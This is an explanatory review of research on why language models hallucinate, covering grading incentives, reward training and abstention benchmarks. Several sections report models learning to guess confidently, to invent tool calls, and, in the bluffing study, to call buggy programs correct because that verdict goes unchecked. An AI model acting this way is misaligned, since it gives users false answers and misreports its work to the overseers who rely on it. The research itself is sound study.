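Kalai and colleagues accept that hallucination rates have fallen substantially. A weaker form of their claim still holds, which is that accuracy-based scores put cautious models at a disadvantage, but a developer that cares enough about caution can accept a lower score. On SimpleQA, that meant giving up two to five points of accuracy. However, all developers face much the same public benchmarks, so the benchmarks alone can't explain why one company's model declines a question that another's answers incorrectly.

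The popular benchmarks also don't explain the rise in hallucinations from o1 to o3, because they gave no credit for abstaining when OpenAI released either model. An unchanged incentive can explain why hallucinations persist, but not why they increased.

### What a binary reward does in training

Binary grading can also enter training as the reward. The algorithm then adjusts the model after every group of responses, without a developer having to choose anything. Kalai and colleagues' survey covers benchmarks rather than training rewards, but Vempala made the connection to training in a December 2025 talk, again titled *Why language models hallucinate*. He said that post-training penalizes "I don't know" as badly as an error, so the model will just guess.

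Ravikumar distinguishes the training signal from the selection of models by their scores, and points out that changing a benchmark affects training only where developers also train on it. GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, is used both as a benchmark and as training data.

A small example shows how a binary reward favors guessing. A model writes eight responses to one question. One is correct, three are abstentions and four are wrong. The correct response earns 1 and the others earn 0, so the average reward is 0.125. Each response's advantage, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, is its reward minus that average.

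| Response | Number | Reward | Advantage of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | +0.875 | +0.875 |
| Abstention | 3 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| Wrong | 4 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.5 |

Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.33, makes all the advantages larger but leaves their signs and proportions alone.

This teaches guessing because training strengthens what the five guesses have in common, even though four of them were wrong and each wrong answer is discouraged as much as an abstention. Suppose all five guesses contain a phrase such as "the most likely answer is", and none of the abstentions does. Training strengthens that phrase once by 0.875 and weakens it four times by 0.125, a net gain of 0.375. A phrase shared by the three abstentions, such as "I can't determine this", loses 0.375. The model becomes more inclined to commit to an answer, even though each wrong answer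 becomes less likely.

This does no harm on the training question if the model also learns the right answer. But the habit of always answering carries over to questions about other things, where the fact that made one response correct won't help. Training sets made up of solvable problems make the problem worse, because abstaining is never the best response.

The size of the effect depends on how often attempts succeed. Let s be the share of responses that attempt an answer and p the share of attempts that are right. The average reward is then sp. The average advantage is p − sp for an attempt and −sp for an abstention, a difference of p. In the example, p is 0.2, and the two advantages are +0.075 and −0.125. For a guessed birthday, p is about 0.003, so the difference is almost zero. The reward therefore encourages answering most strongly where the model is often right, which is where answering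 makes sense. It can lead to confident false answers about obscure facts only if the habit of answering spreads from questions of moderate difficulty to questions the model has almost no chance of getting right.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward model learns from people who often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A language model can then raise its reward by sounding sure. If that is right, the incentive to bluff would remain even with human judgement in place of automatic checks, but it would come from annotators' preferences rather than binary scoring.

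### From an ideal test-taker to a trained model

Observation 1 is about a test-taker that knows the scoring rule, has beliefs about the answers and chooses the response that maximizes its expected score. A language model in training produces responses, but it doesn't deliberately reason this way, and an algorithm makes some of its responses more likely. Whether the trained model behaves like the test-taker depends on which responses it happens to sample during training and how it generalizes from them.

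A group without a correct answer gives no training signal, and such groups are common on hard questions. If each guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, a group of eight guesses contains a correct one only about 2% of the time, and a group of 64 only 16% of the time. Observation 1 applies to such questions as much as it does at even odds, because any chance above zero makes guessing the better choice, but training rarely gives a signal on them.

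If all eight responses name an answer, training compares right answers with wrong ones and has no abstentions to discourage. The reward can therefore teach a model to stop abstaining, but it can't have taught a model to guess if that model already guessed every time. Base models start with a strong tendency to guess. According to the blog *Paper close reading*, web text that starts to state someone's birthday nearly always continues with a date and hardly ever with "I don't know".

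The blogger also asks whether a developer could train a model to guess on multiple-choice tests and be honest elsewhere. In principle it could, and guessing would then do no harm outside the tests. This would be hard with current tests, because a SimpleQA question looks like something a user might ask, and nothing in it indicates that a wrong answer carries no penalty. Kalai and colleagues describe today's models as always in exam mode for this reason. Questions with lettered options are easier to recognize as tests, so guessing encouraged by GPQA or MMLU-Pro may carry over to ordinary conversation less than guessing encouraged by open questions, though the survey counts both kinds of test alike.

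These doubts apply differently to the two routes. Selection by benchmark doesn't require models to generalize from one question to another, because developers compare whole models. It does require developers to put accuracy first. The training reward doesn't depend on developers' priorities in choosing between models, but it can only act through the responses a model samples. It is also the better candidate for explaining o3, because the amount and kind of reinforcement learning can change from one model to the next while the benchmarks stay the same. The system card for o3 doesn't give enough detail to tell whether that happened.

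### An old idea

When the preprint came out, the machine-learning researcher Ravid Shwartz Ziv objected that its point was decades old. He is right about the arithmetic. Chow's threshold rule dates from 1970, and the preprint itself lists India's engineering and medical entrance exams, the American Mathematics Competitions and earlier versions of the SAT among tests that have penalized wrong answers or rewarded blanks. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, published the following week, also treats the idea as familiar, and presents the claim that changes to training and evaluation could fix the problem as the new part.

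Kalai and his co-authors call the proof of Observation 1 trivial and write that others had already noticed that binary grading fails to measure hallucination. Their stated contribution is an explanation of why known remedies don't catch on. Researchers had looked for the perfect hallucination test and published many ways to reduce hallucinations, but few had asked what keeps developers from adopting them. In its post, OpenAI concludes that adding a few uncertainty-aware tests isn't enough and that the scoring of widely used tests must change.

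The reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend on its least tested claim, that developers leave hallucinations in place because of their scoreboards. Nobody disputes that guessing scores better than leaving a blank when wrong answers aren't penalized. But the claim about developers concerns how companies make decisions, and Observation 1 can't establish whether it is true. Someone can accept the whole proof and still think that models guess mainly because they can't tell when they don't know the answer, and that they would keep guessing under any scoring rule.

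## The case that the cause lies elsewhere

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to pretraining and blame grading only for their persistence. A reader can accept that origin and still doubt that grading explains why hallucinations persist. Other researchers point to models whose confidence doesn't match their accuracy, or to long answers, which leave more room for mistakes.

### Facts the model never learned

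The pretraining argument compares writing with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. A model that can't tell true statements from false ones will also write false ones. Theorem 1 in the *Nature* paper makes this precise.

Kalai and colleagues divide all the plausible texts a model might produce into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They assume that the training text contains no errors, which is generous, since real mistakes in the text would only make the model worse. Their test of judgement mixes two kinds of statement in equal parts: valid ones, as often as they occur in the training distribution, and errors picked at random from E. The model's own probabilities supply the verdicts. A statement passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise it fails. The theorem is then

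error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements that pass and their total probability in the training distribution.

The proof starts from the fact that twice the judging error equals the share of random errors that pass plus the share of valid statements that fail. Each error that passes has a probability above 1/|E|, so if a tenth of the possible errors pass, together they make up more than a tenth of what the model writes. If valid statements fail, the model gives low probabilities to statements that appear in the training distribution. When δ is small, the model writes low-probability statements about as often as the training distribution contains them. The valid ones make up at most |V|/|E| of its output,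 and the rest of them are errors.

Suppose a model has never seen one person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date, including the right one, falls just below it. The model therefore rejects them all. The right date makes up half of the test, so the model's judging error is 50%. No date passes, so δ is zero, and the theorem gives a minimum writing error of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual writing error, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

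The result matters only if δ is small, and *Why language models hallucinate* explains why pretraining keeps it small. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling their probabilities by a single factor would lower the training loss, so training would push toward that correction. Kalai and colleagues treat a small δ as a weak form of calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and actual frequencies. A finished model need not stay calibrated in this sense. For example, a model that used a table of questions and answers and a calculator, and responded "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Its δ would be large, so its lack of errors would be consistent with the theorem.

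For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, the theorem leads to an estimate based on how often each fact occurs in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. If 20 of 100 butterflies in a net are the only ones of their species in the net, the next butterfly has roughly a 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet caught. In the same way, the share of birthdays that appear once is an estimate of the share the model has never seen. The model can judge the validity of unseen birthdays no better than a coin toss, so it misjudges half of that 20%, and the theorem doubles the resulting 10% to give an error rate of 20%.

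The exact bound is weaker than the slogan's 20%. With N training examples, it subtracts from that figure (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, δ and a small term for the number of wrong dates. Even if δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is less than 8% at a million examples and about 18% at a hundred million. The 20% also assumes that questions come up as often as they do in the training text, where people ask about Einstein far more than about a stranger. It therefore can't predict a score on SimpleQA, whose questions are deliberately hard.

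In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated learner need not err much more often than this. Their learner memorizes every answer it has seen. On an unseen question, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate is at most about the share of facts that appear once in the training data. It errs because it copies how often people abstain on a question, even when it doesn't know the answer.

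Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this relation by controlling how often each fact occurred in the training data. *PNAS* published the study in February 2026 and listed the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech. Those initials and affiliations match Kalai and Vempala, who proposed the theory, so they appear to have reviewed its first empirical test.

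Miao and Kearns first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on samples of 10,000 film facts, each giving an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate (the share of facts that appeared only once) rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The rise is half as steep as the singleton rate alone would suggest, but the bound also subtracts miscalibration, which increased too. Miao and Kearns didn't strictly check the bound, because the size of each effect varied considerably between models, so their result supports the direction of the relation but not its exact form.

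Miao and Kearns next fine-tuned four older language models, two T5 and two GPT-2 models, on invented biographies. The models again hallucinated less when a smaller share of the facts were one-off. Miao and Kearns also reduced hallucination without changing that share. In the smaller T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training cut the hallucination rate by about 40%. They think the repetition makes the model write more about facts it has learned well. That helps when the model can choose whom to write about, but not when a user asks for a particular person's birthday. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about level after the repetition, while it kept improving slowly in the model trained normally.

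The 40% figure is unlikely to carry over to current chatbots. Late repetition increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models, which are closer to chatbots in design, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. The experiments also involved no reinforcement learning, so they support the account of how hallucinations arise but don't test why they persist.

Missing knowledge predicts which subjects a model will get wrong, which the scoring rule can't do because it is the same for every subject. Language models rarely err on country capitals, which appear repeatedly in training text, but they do err on obscure birthdays. Missing knowledge also predicts that a base model will make false statements before any training with a reward. The two explanations are compatible, since a model's knowledge determines how likely its answer is to be right, and the reward affects what it does when that chance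 is low. But as the PersonQA scores showed, missing knowledge alone explains o4-mini's errors better than o3's.

Some errors occur because a model handles a task badly, not because it lacks a fact. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one D. V3 had trouble partly because it processes the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letters. Longer reasoning can fix this sort of mistake because the question contains everything needed to answer it, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

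### Familiar names and unfamiliar facts

A model might also guess because it doesn't notice that it lacks the answer. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which examines the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The researchers identified features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts) and traced how they strengthen or suppress one another.

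Researchers asked a model which sport Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, plays. It apologized and said it couldn't find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features made the model abstain. These features appear to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant anything, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened them further. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "basketball".

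The researchers tested the mechanism by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes expressed uncertainty. Post-training seems to have created the default, because when the researchers removed the chat format and let the model continue a sentence about Batkin's sport, it wrote "pickleball".

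This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact requested. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. The "known" features were active, though less so than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, to name a paper by the less famous researcher Josh Batson. Recognizing Karpathy's name probably turned off the model's default of declining to answer, even though it had no reliable memory of his papers.

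This is a partial account of one model. Activating the "unknown name" features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many interventions worked only at strengths far above natural levels. Claude 3.5 Haiku also doesn't write a long chain of thought before it answers, so the mechanism may work differently in o3.

If the mechanism is general, errors should cluster on people and topics that a model recognizes but has little information about, and should be less common on entirely unfamiliar names. A penalty for errors should also help less than the threshold rule implies, because a model with high confidence in a wrong answer has no reason to abstain. Experiments by Kalai and colleagues offer some support. The researchers told four frontier models from 2025 the penalty for an error. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model scored below zero and would have done better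 by abstaining on every question. The models did abstain more as the stated penalty rose, so they could detect some of their own uncertainty and respond to it. The questions came from SimpleQA, whose difficulty probably makes models look more overconfident than they are in ordinary use.

Binary grading could also explain why a model misjudges what it knows. By rewarding correct guesses, it could teach the model to treat weaker recognition as enough to answer. Anthropic's researchers studied a finished model, so they couldn't tell whether training had moved that threshold.

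### Longer answers and more claims

PersonQA and SimpleQA ask for a single fact, while many users want an explanation with sources. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests such requests with 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The instructions require the tested model to cite a source for every factual claim, except in programming, where the judge looks for invented packages and functions instead.

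An automatic judge extracts individual claims from the answers, searches for the cited sources and reads them in full, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't support what the model wrote. In one example from *HalluHard*, a model cites the real SimpleQA paper but says the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. In a check on more than 120 claims, the judge agreed with two human annotators on 97% of references and 88% of content. The hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims, not questions, that fail, and abstentions don't count toward it.

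On the legal questions in the table, GPT-5.2 was much more reliable with some reasoning than with none, but additional effort helped unevenly. For Claude Opus 4.5 it made almost no difference.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Claims extracted | Hallucinated claims | Distinct references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 1,267 | 46.4% | 647 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 1,449 | 28.8% | 798 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 1,472 | 33.5% | 882 |
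| GPT-5.2 | High | 1,477 | 25.7% | 920 |
| Opus 4.5 | Low | 1,184 | 46.2% | 734 |
| Opus 4.5 | Medium | 1,389 | 44.7% | 895 |
| Opus 4.5 | High | 1,454 | 44.8% | 1,073 |

Fan and colleagues suggest that stronger reasoning leads to longer and more detailed answers, which carry more risk of hallucination. Between low and high effort, Opus 4.5's hallucination rate per claim fell by 1.4 points, but multiplying the rate by the number of claims gives roughly 550 hallucinated claims at low effort and 650 at high. The true increase may be larger, because the sample took at most five claims from each answer. But having more claims doesn't by itself raise the rate per claim. For length to cancel out the benefit of reasoning, the added claims must be less reliable than the others, which is plausible if they go into finer detail.

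Length matters more if one counts whole answers. In Kalai and colleagues' theory, a response with even one falsehood is an error. If each claim in an answer has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with one claim is wrong 5% of the time and an answer with ten claims is wrong about 40% of the time, even if the model knows just as much and is no more willing to guess. OpenAI's explanation that o3 makes more claims would predict this increase for long answers, but it can't explain errors on tests that grade one fact per question.

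In law, research and medicine, the benchmark's hallucination rates also rose from turn to turn, a pattern that a single-answer test can't show. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own earlier mistakes. On research questions, they found that between 4% and 20% of the false references from the first turn reappeared later, so repeated references are a small part of the total for most models. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation because the requests tended to narrow from building a whole program to fixing one function.

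Web access helped with missing knowledge but didn't remove the errors. When GPT-5.2 used reasoning on research questions, search cut its share of false references from 28% to 6%, but its share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell only from 74% to 52%. Fan and colleagues note that the models couldn't open the PDFs they found links to, which contain the details of many papers. A model can then find a real source, know only part of what it contains, and still have instructions to cite it.

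Incentives can still play a part here. If a reward depends only on the final answer, the model gets no penalty for an unsupported detail along the way and no benefit from leaving it out. On the length account, errors should also increase with the number of claims and turns, even when the model's willingness to answer stays the same.

### Obscure things and invented ones

Fan and colleagues ran a separate test of 350 short questions to see when models abstain. For art and research papers, they used the same question templates to ask about invented items and about real but obscure ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations and works by little-known artists in local galleries. Models tended to abstain on the invented items and give false answers about the obscure ones.

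The result fits Anthropic's mechanism well. The model doesn't recognize an invented title, while an obscure real one may have left enough of a trace to switch off the default. Fan and colleagues explain the result partly through the grading account. They suggest, citing Kalai and his co-authors, that a model has an incentive to guess about niche items because it has some chance of being right.

That incentive looks too weak to explain guessing on some of the questions. One question requires the DOI, a long identifying code, of a paper with six citations. A model that hasn't memorized the code has practically no chance of guessing it. As with an unseen birthday, a binary reward would hardly ever reinforce such a guess, so grading can explain the guessing here only if models learn the habit on easier questions and carry it over. The familiarity account doesn't depend on that carryover, though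 the test can't rule out that both causes contribute.

Fan and colleagues compared two model families and found that GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning than without it, especially on niche items, while DeepSeek's model showed the reverse trend. They suspect that effective reasoning makes a model more aware of the limits of its knowledge. But both comparisons turn reasoning on or off in an already trained model, so they can't isolate how the training rewards affected its willingness to abstain.

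## Whether verifiable-reward training itself makes models guess

Comparing o1 with o3 can't show whether verifiable-reward training makes a model guess, because OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning on both. The company hasn't said how the two differ in training data, amount of training or reward, and any of these could have made o3 more likely to answer. The blog post *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?* reports that GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, also declined fewer questions and hallucinated more, and suggests that a change at an earlier stage of OpenAI's training may be the cause.

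Researchers can better isolate the effect of reinforcement learning by testing one model before and after it, which holds pretraining fixed. Better still, they can train copies of one model under different rewards, so that only the reward varies. Both designs require access to the model at each stage, so the evidence comes from open models, most of them far smaller than o3.

### Unanswerable questions and unknown answers

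Some questions have no answer, and others have an answer that the model doesn't know. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, give the example of an owner who asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't say what the dog weighs. More knowledge wouldn't help the model answer, and a careful reader can see that the weight is missing. A question about a stranger's birthday does have an answer, but nothing in its wording shows that the model doesn't know it.

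Under binary grading, problems without an answer give no training signal if the checker makes no errors, and training sets usually leave them out anyway because a checker needs a reference answer. So if training makes models less likely to abstain on unanswerable questions, the tendency to answer must have generalized from solvable ones. But when a problem has an answer and the model is unsure of it, some guesses are correct, and training reinforces them directly.

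### The hallucination tax

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether the habit spreads. They trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems with a binary reward. They used PPO, an older relative of GRPO that doesn't compare responses within a group. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

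Song and colleagues counted how often each model gave that reply to unanswerable questions before and after training. The test sets were 600 simple word problems, 1,032 factual questions such as where all aliens live, and 246 competition problems that the researchers had made unanswerable. Every model abstained less after training on all three sets. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the word problems before training and 8% afterwards. On the altered competition problems, no model abstained more than 2% of the time after training.

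Song and colleagues write that training can cut abstention by more than 80%. That is a relative fall from a low starting point, since before training, the models abstained on at most about a fifth of the unanswerable questions on average. Only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box counted as an abstention, so a response that only explained which number was missing would have counted as a failure.

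They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by editing solvable problems. In one original, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver must find it from the average of the rest. The edited version omits "starting with 1", so it has no unique solution. A model trained only on solvable problems assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37, while one trained on the mixture replied that it didn't know.

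After training on the mixture, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems and 99% of the unanswerable factual questions. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K, the school mathematics set, and from 57% to 50% on a set of 40 competition problems, but stayed at 72% on a larger set. The 1.5-billion-parameter model changed little after training on the 10% mixture and abstained often only when 30% of the problems were unanswerable.

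The reward was still either 0 or 1, but abstaining now sometimes earned the 1. This suggests that the damage in the first experiment came from a training set in which abstaining never did. But the 99% may be misleadingly high, because a model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%. All five tests of answerable questions were in mathematics and related competition subjects, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model still answered ordinary factual questions. Two of the researchers also reviewed a sample of 300 unanswerable training problems and judged about 87% of o3-mini's edits correct, so training probably rewarded some abstentions on problems that had a solution.

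The habit may also spread beyond mathematics. Ravikumar describes a 2026 experiment by Yin and colleagues in which training a model on GSM8K, without any tools, made it more likely to invent tool calls when it had no suitable tool. Only prompting a model to reason produced the same increase, so the reward can't be the whole cause. The invented tool calls resemble o3's invented actions more than its wrong dates of birth.

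### Learning from examples and learning from rewards

AbstentionBench covers many more kinds of question. Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 data sets with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly, because they lack context, rest on a false premise, depend on taste, concern events after the model's training, or have no known or clear answer. Their main measure is abstention recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstains. A small language model judges whether each response abstains, counting any clear statement of uncertainty or of a flaw in the question. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time.

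Kirichenko and colleagues' headline finding is that reasoning training lowers abstention by 24% on average. This average comes from two models, each compared with the ordinary chat model its developers started from. The table gives these comparisons and two others they made with the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training.

| Model | Added training | Accuracy before → after | Abstention recall before → after |
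|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Llama 70B) | Imitation of reasoning examples | 78% → 81% | 66% → 46% |
| s1.1 (Qwen 32B) | Imitation of reasoning examples | 75% → 80% | 71% → 43% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Verifiable-reward training | 74% → 75% | 53% → 51% |
| Tülu 3 70B | Verifiable-reward training | 79% → 79% | 67% → 66% |

The large falls, of 20 and 28 percentage points, both occurred in models that learned to reason by copying worked examples. Their developers did not use reinforcement learning at that stage, so no reward penalized the models for abstaining. Examples that nearly always end in an answer could have taught them to guess rather than abstain, or they could have copied the habit from a teacher that had learned it through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 as the teacher for the first of these models. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

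The Tülu models provide the cleaner test of verifiable rewards, and their abstention recall fell by only one or two points. Kirichenko and colleagues describe this as a degradation, and recall did fall at both model sizes, but the change is small compared with the effects of other training stages. In the 8B model, the preceding stage, which trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, had raised abstention recall from 43% to 53%. Tülu's reinforcement learning used mathematics problems and instructions that a program can check for compliance, and longer or harder training might lower recall more.

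OpenAI's o1 scored 66% on abstention recall, close to GPT-4o's 69%, so reasoning models don't necessarily abstain much less than ordinary ones. Models sometimes failed to abstain for reasons other than ignorance. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of doubt in the models' reasoning than in their final answers, which were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but don't use it to abstain. Rewarding definite answers would produce this gap, but so would training on examples that always end in a definite answer.

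### Accuracy on questions of fact

o3 did worse on questions that have an answer the model may not know, and AbstentionBench has few of these. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, studied such questions using SimpleQA and TriviaQA. They sorted released models by how the developers had trained them and compared each with a non-reasoning counterpart.

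Models that first imitated reasoning examples and then went through reinforcement learning were more accurate than their counterparts. DeepSeek-R1, for example, answered 28.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, against 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Models trained with reinforcement learning alone mostly did worse. Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL-Zero fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. Models that only imitated examples also lost accuracy on average. Yao and colleagues conclude that the full sequence reduces hallucination and that either step alone increases it. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, however, still describes the effect of the full sequence as debated.

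These results are weak evidence about guessing, because accuracy doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from an abstention. Guessing more often would raise accuracy slightly, so MiMo's loss of 30 points must have another cause. Yao and colleagues found one possible cause in a similar model, DeepMath-Zero, whose reasoning got stuck in repetition in 15–18% of the wrong responses they examined, sometimes without reaching an answer. R1's gain could come from better recall, more attempts or both.

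The comparisons are also less precise than the categories suggest. The Qwen3-32B result compares one finished model with its reasoning switched on and off, so it doesn't test the effect of training. Yao and colleagues claim that the weaker pipelines erase a model's internal information about its own uncertainty, but nine of their ten figures for this are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores. This looks like an error in the table, so the claim deserves little weight until someone repeats the test.

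### The same model under a binary reward

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, directly tested whether training with a binary reward makes models guess. They trained two ordinary chat models with GRPO and a binary reward on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. They counted correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and also tested the models on TriviaQA, which they hadn't used in training. The starting models had instructions to abstain when uncertain.

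| Model and test | Right before → after | Wrong before → after | Abstained before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 23.0% → 37.0% | 44.5% → 63.0% | 32.5% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 49.7% → 64.2% | 33.3% → 35.8% | 17.0% → 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 38.7% → 56.3% | 55.3% → 43.7% | 6.0% → 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 71.6% → 76.8% | 27.1% → 23.2% | 1.3% → 0% |

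Abstention disappeared in every case, as the grading account predicts, but errors did not always increase. The Llama model had abstained on only 6% of Natural Questions, yet its accuracy rose by 17.6 points, so most of the gain came from questions it had previously answered wrong. Qwen's accuracy also improved, but its errors on Natural Questions rose by 18.5 points because it had previously abstained much more often.

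Whether training improved Qwen's score depends on L, the penalty for a wrong answer. On Natural Questions, its accuracy rose by 14 points and its error rate by 18.5 points, so training raised its score if L is below about 0.76 and lowered it if L is higher. Training raised the Llama model's score at any penalty.

Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on the reference answers without any reward. Abstention again fell to zero, with even more errors than under the binary reward. A model can therefore stop abstaining without reinforcement learning. But when they kept GRPO and the same data and deducted a point for each error, the Llama model abstained on 53.6% of Natural Questions. Only the reward differed from the binary-reward run, so the reward can determine whether a model abstains on about half the questions or on none.

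Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, found the same effect in two small models trained on medical exam questions with four options. The reward was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and −0.5 for "I don't know". A random guess also earns −0.5 on average (0.25 − 0.75), so any knowledge of the answer makes answering worth more than abstaining. The models abstained on 6.6% and 7.3% of questions before training and on none afterwards. The test set had only about 100 questions, so this was a change of roughly seven responses per model.

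A reward of 0 or 1 does not always suppress abstention either. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training with a binary reward, set by a checker that compares the content of a response with retrieved documents. Two Qwen3 models trained this way learned to abstain when they were uncertain. Answer-only grading suppresses abstention because it gives an abstention zero.

### Bluffing and learned falsehoods

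A model can give a false answer even when it has the information to do better. To study this, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, had models judge whether a short program contained a bug. A "buggy" verdict earned r points only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. If the model finds such an input with probability p, an honest verdict on a buggy program earns pr points on average. A "correct" verdict was never checked, so a model that bluffed by calling a buggy program correct always earned b points. Honesty should therefore win when pr/b is above 1.

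Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on programs, logic puzzles and grade-school mathematics, with "I don't know" as the answer that is always rewarded. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with pr/b above 1 ended in the collapse they were looking for, and in six they found a lower value at which every run collapsed. Binary grading is the extreme case, in which abstaining earns no reward. On one type of logic puzzle, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activity before training could still detect the truth after the model had learned to bluff, so training had changed the answers without removing the information behind them.

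The rule isn't exact, because p changes as a model improves. In one set of runs, pr/b started at 0.95, slightly too low to favor honesty, but all four models recovered because their proofs got better during training. Four copies whose honest answers earned points at random, with the same starting average, all ended up bluffing.

Training can also teach a model false information. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) examines false statements in the reasoning behind correct answers. GRPO reinforces these statements along with the rest of the response. For example, a model might reason that Mount Everest is in Arizona, drop the idea, and still correctly name Everest as the highest mountain.

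One study trained six open models on factual questions with an outcome-only reward and collected false statements from reasoning that had led to a correct answer. It made each false statement one of four options in a multiple-choice question and measured how often the model chose it before and after the training step that rewarded that reasoning. The rate rose by 4.83 points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements the models had made on questions outside the training set. Falsehoods that a model had retracted in its reasoning were reinforced about as much as those it hadn't. Models also became 7.23% less likely, on average, to abstain when asked about a reinforced falsehood.

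The effect was strongest on hard questions, as the advantage formula implies. If one response in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.65, whereas if seven are correct, each of them has an advantage of about 0.38. A lucky answer to a hard question therefore reinforces everything in its reasoning far more than a correct answer to an easy question does. False statements are easier to produce on multiple-choice tests than in conversation, so the 4.83 points don't translate into a hallucination rate. But a penalty for wrong final answers would not remove this mechanism, because the final answers here were right.

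### Thinking longer without more training

Reasoning models also spend more tokens on each question, which might make them guess more regardless of their rewards. Researchers can often test this by changing how long a model reasons without retraining it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports opposite effects in different models. When OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer on SimpleQA, 95% of its new errors were on questions it had not attempted with less reasoning. With xAI's Grok-3 mini, 93% of the errors that disappeared became abstentions. In both models, longer reasoning changed the willingness to answer more than the ability to recall facts.

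Kirichenko and colleagues found that s1.1 abstained less on one set of unanswerable problems and no more on another as they raised its token limit from 512 to 4,096. The results for o1 were mixed. Newer models' hallucination rates change little overall with more reasoning. In *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that checks answers against a fully specified artificial world, GPT-5.5 hallucinated on 4.8% of questions both without reasoning and at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at maximum effort, mostly because of questions about cause and effect.

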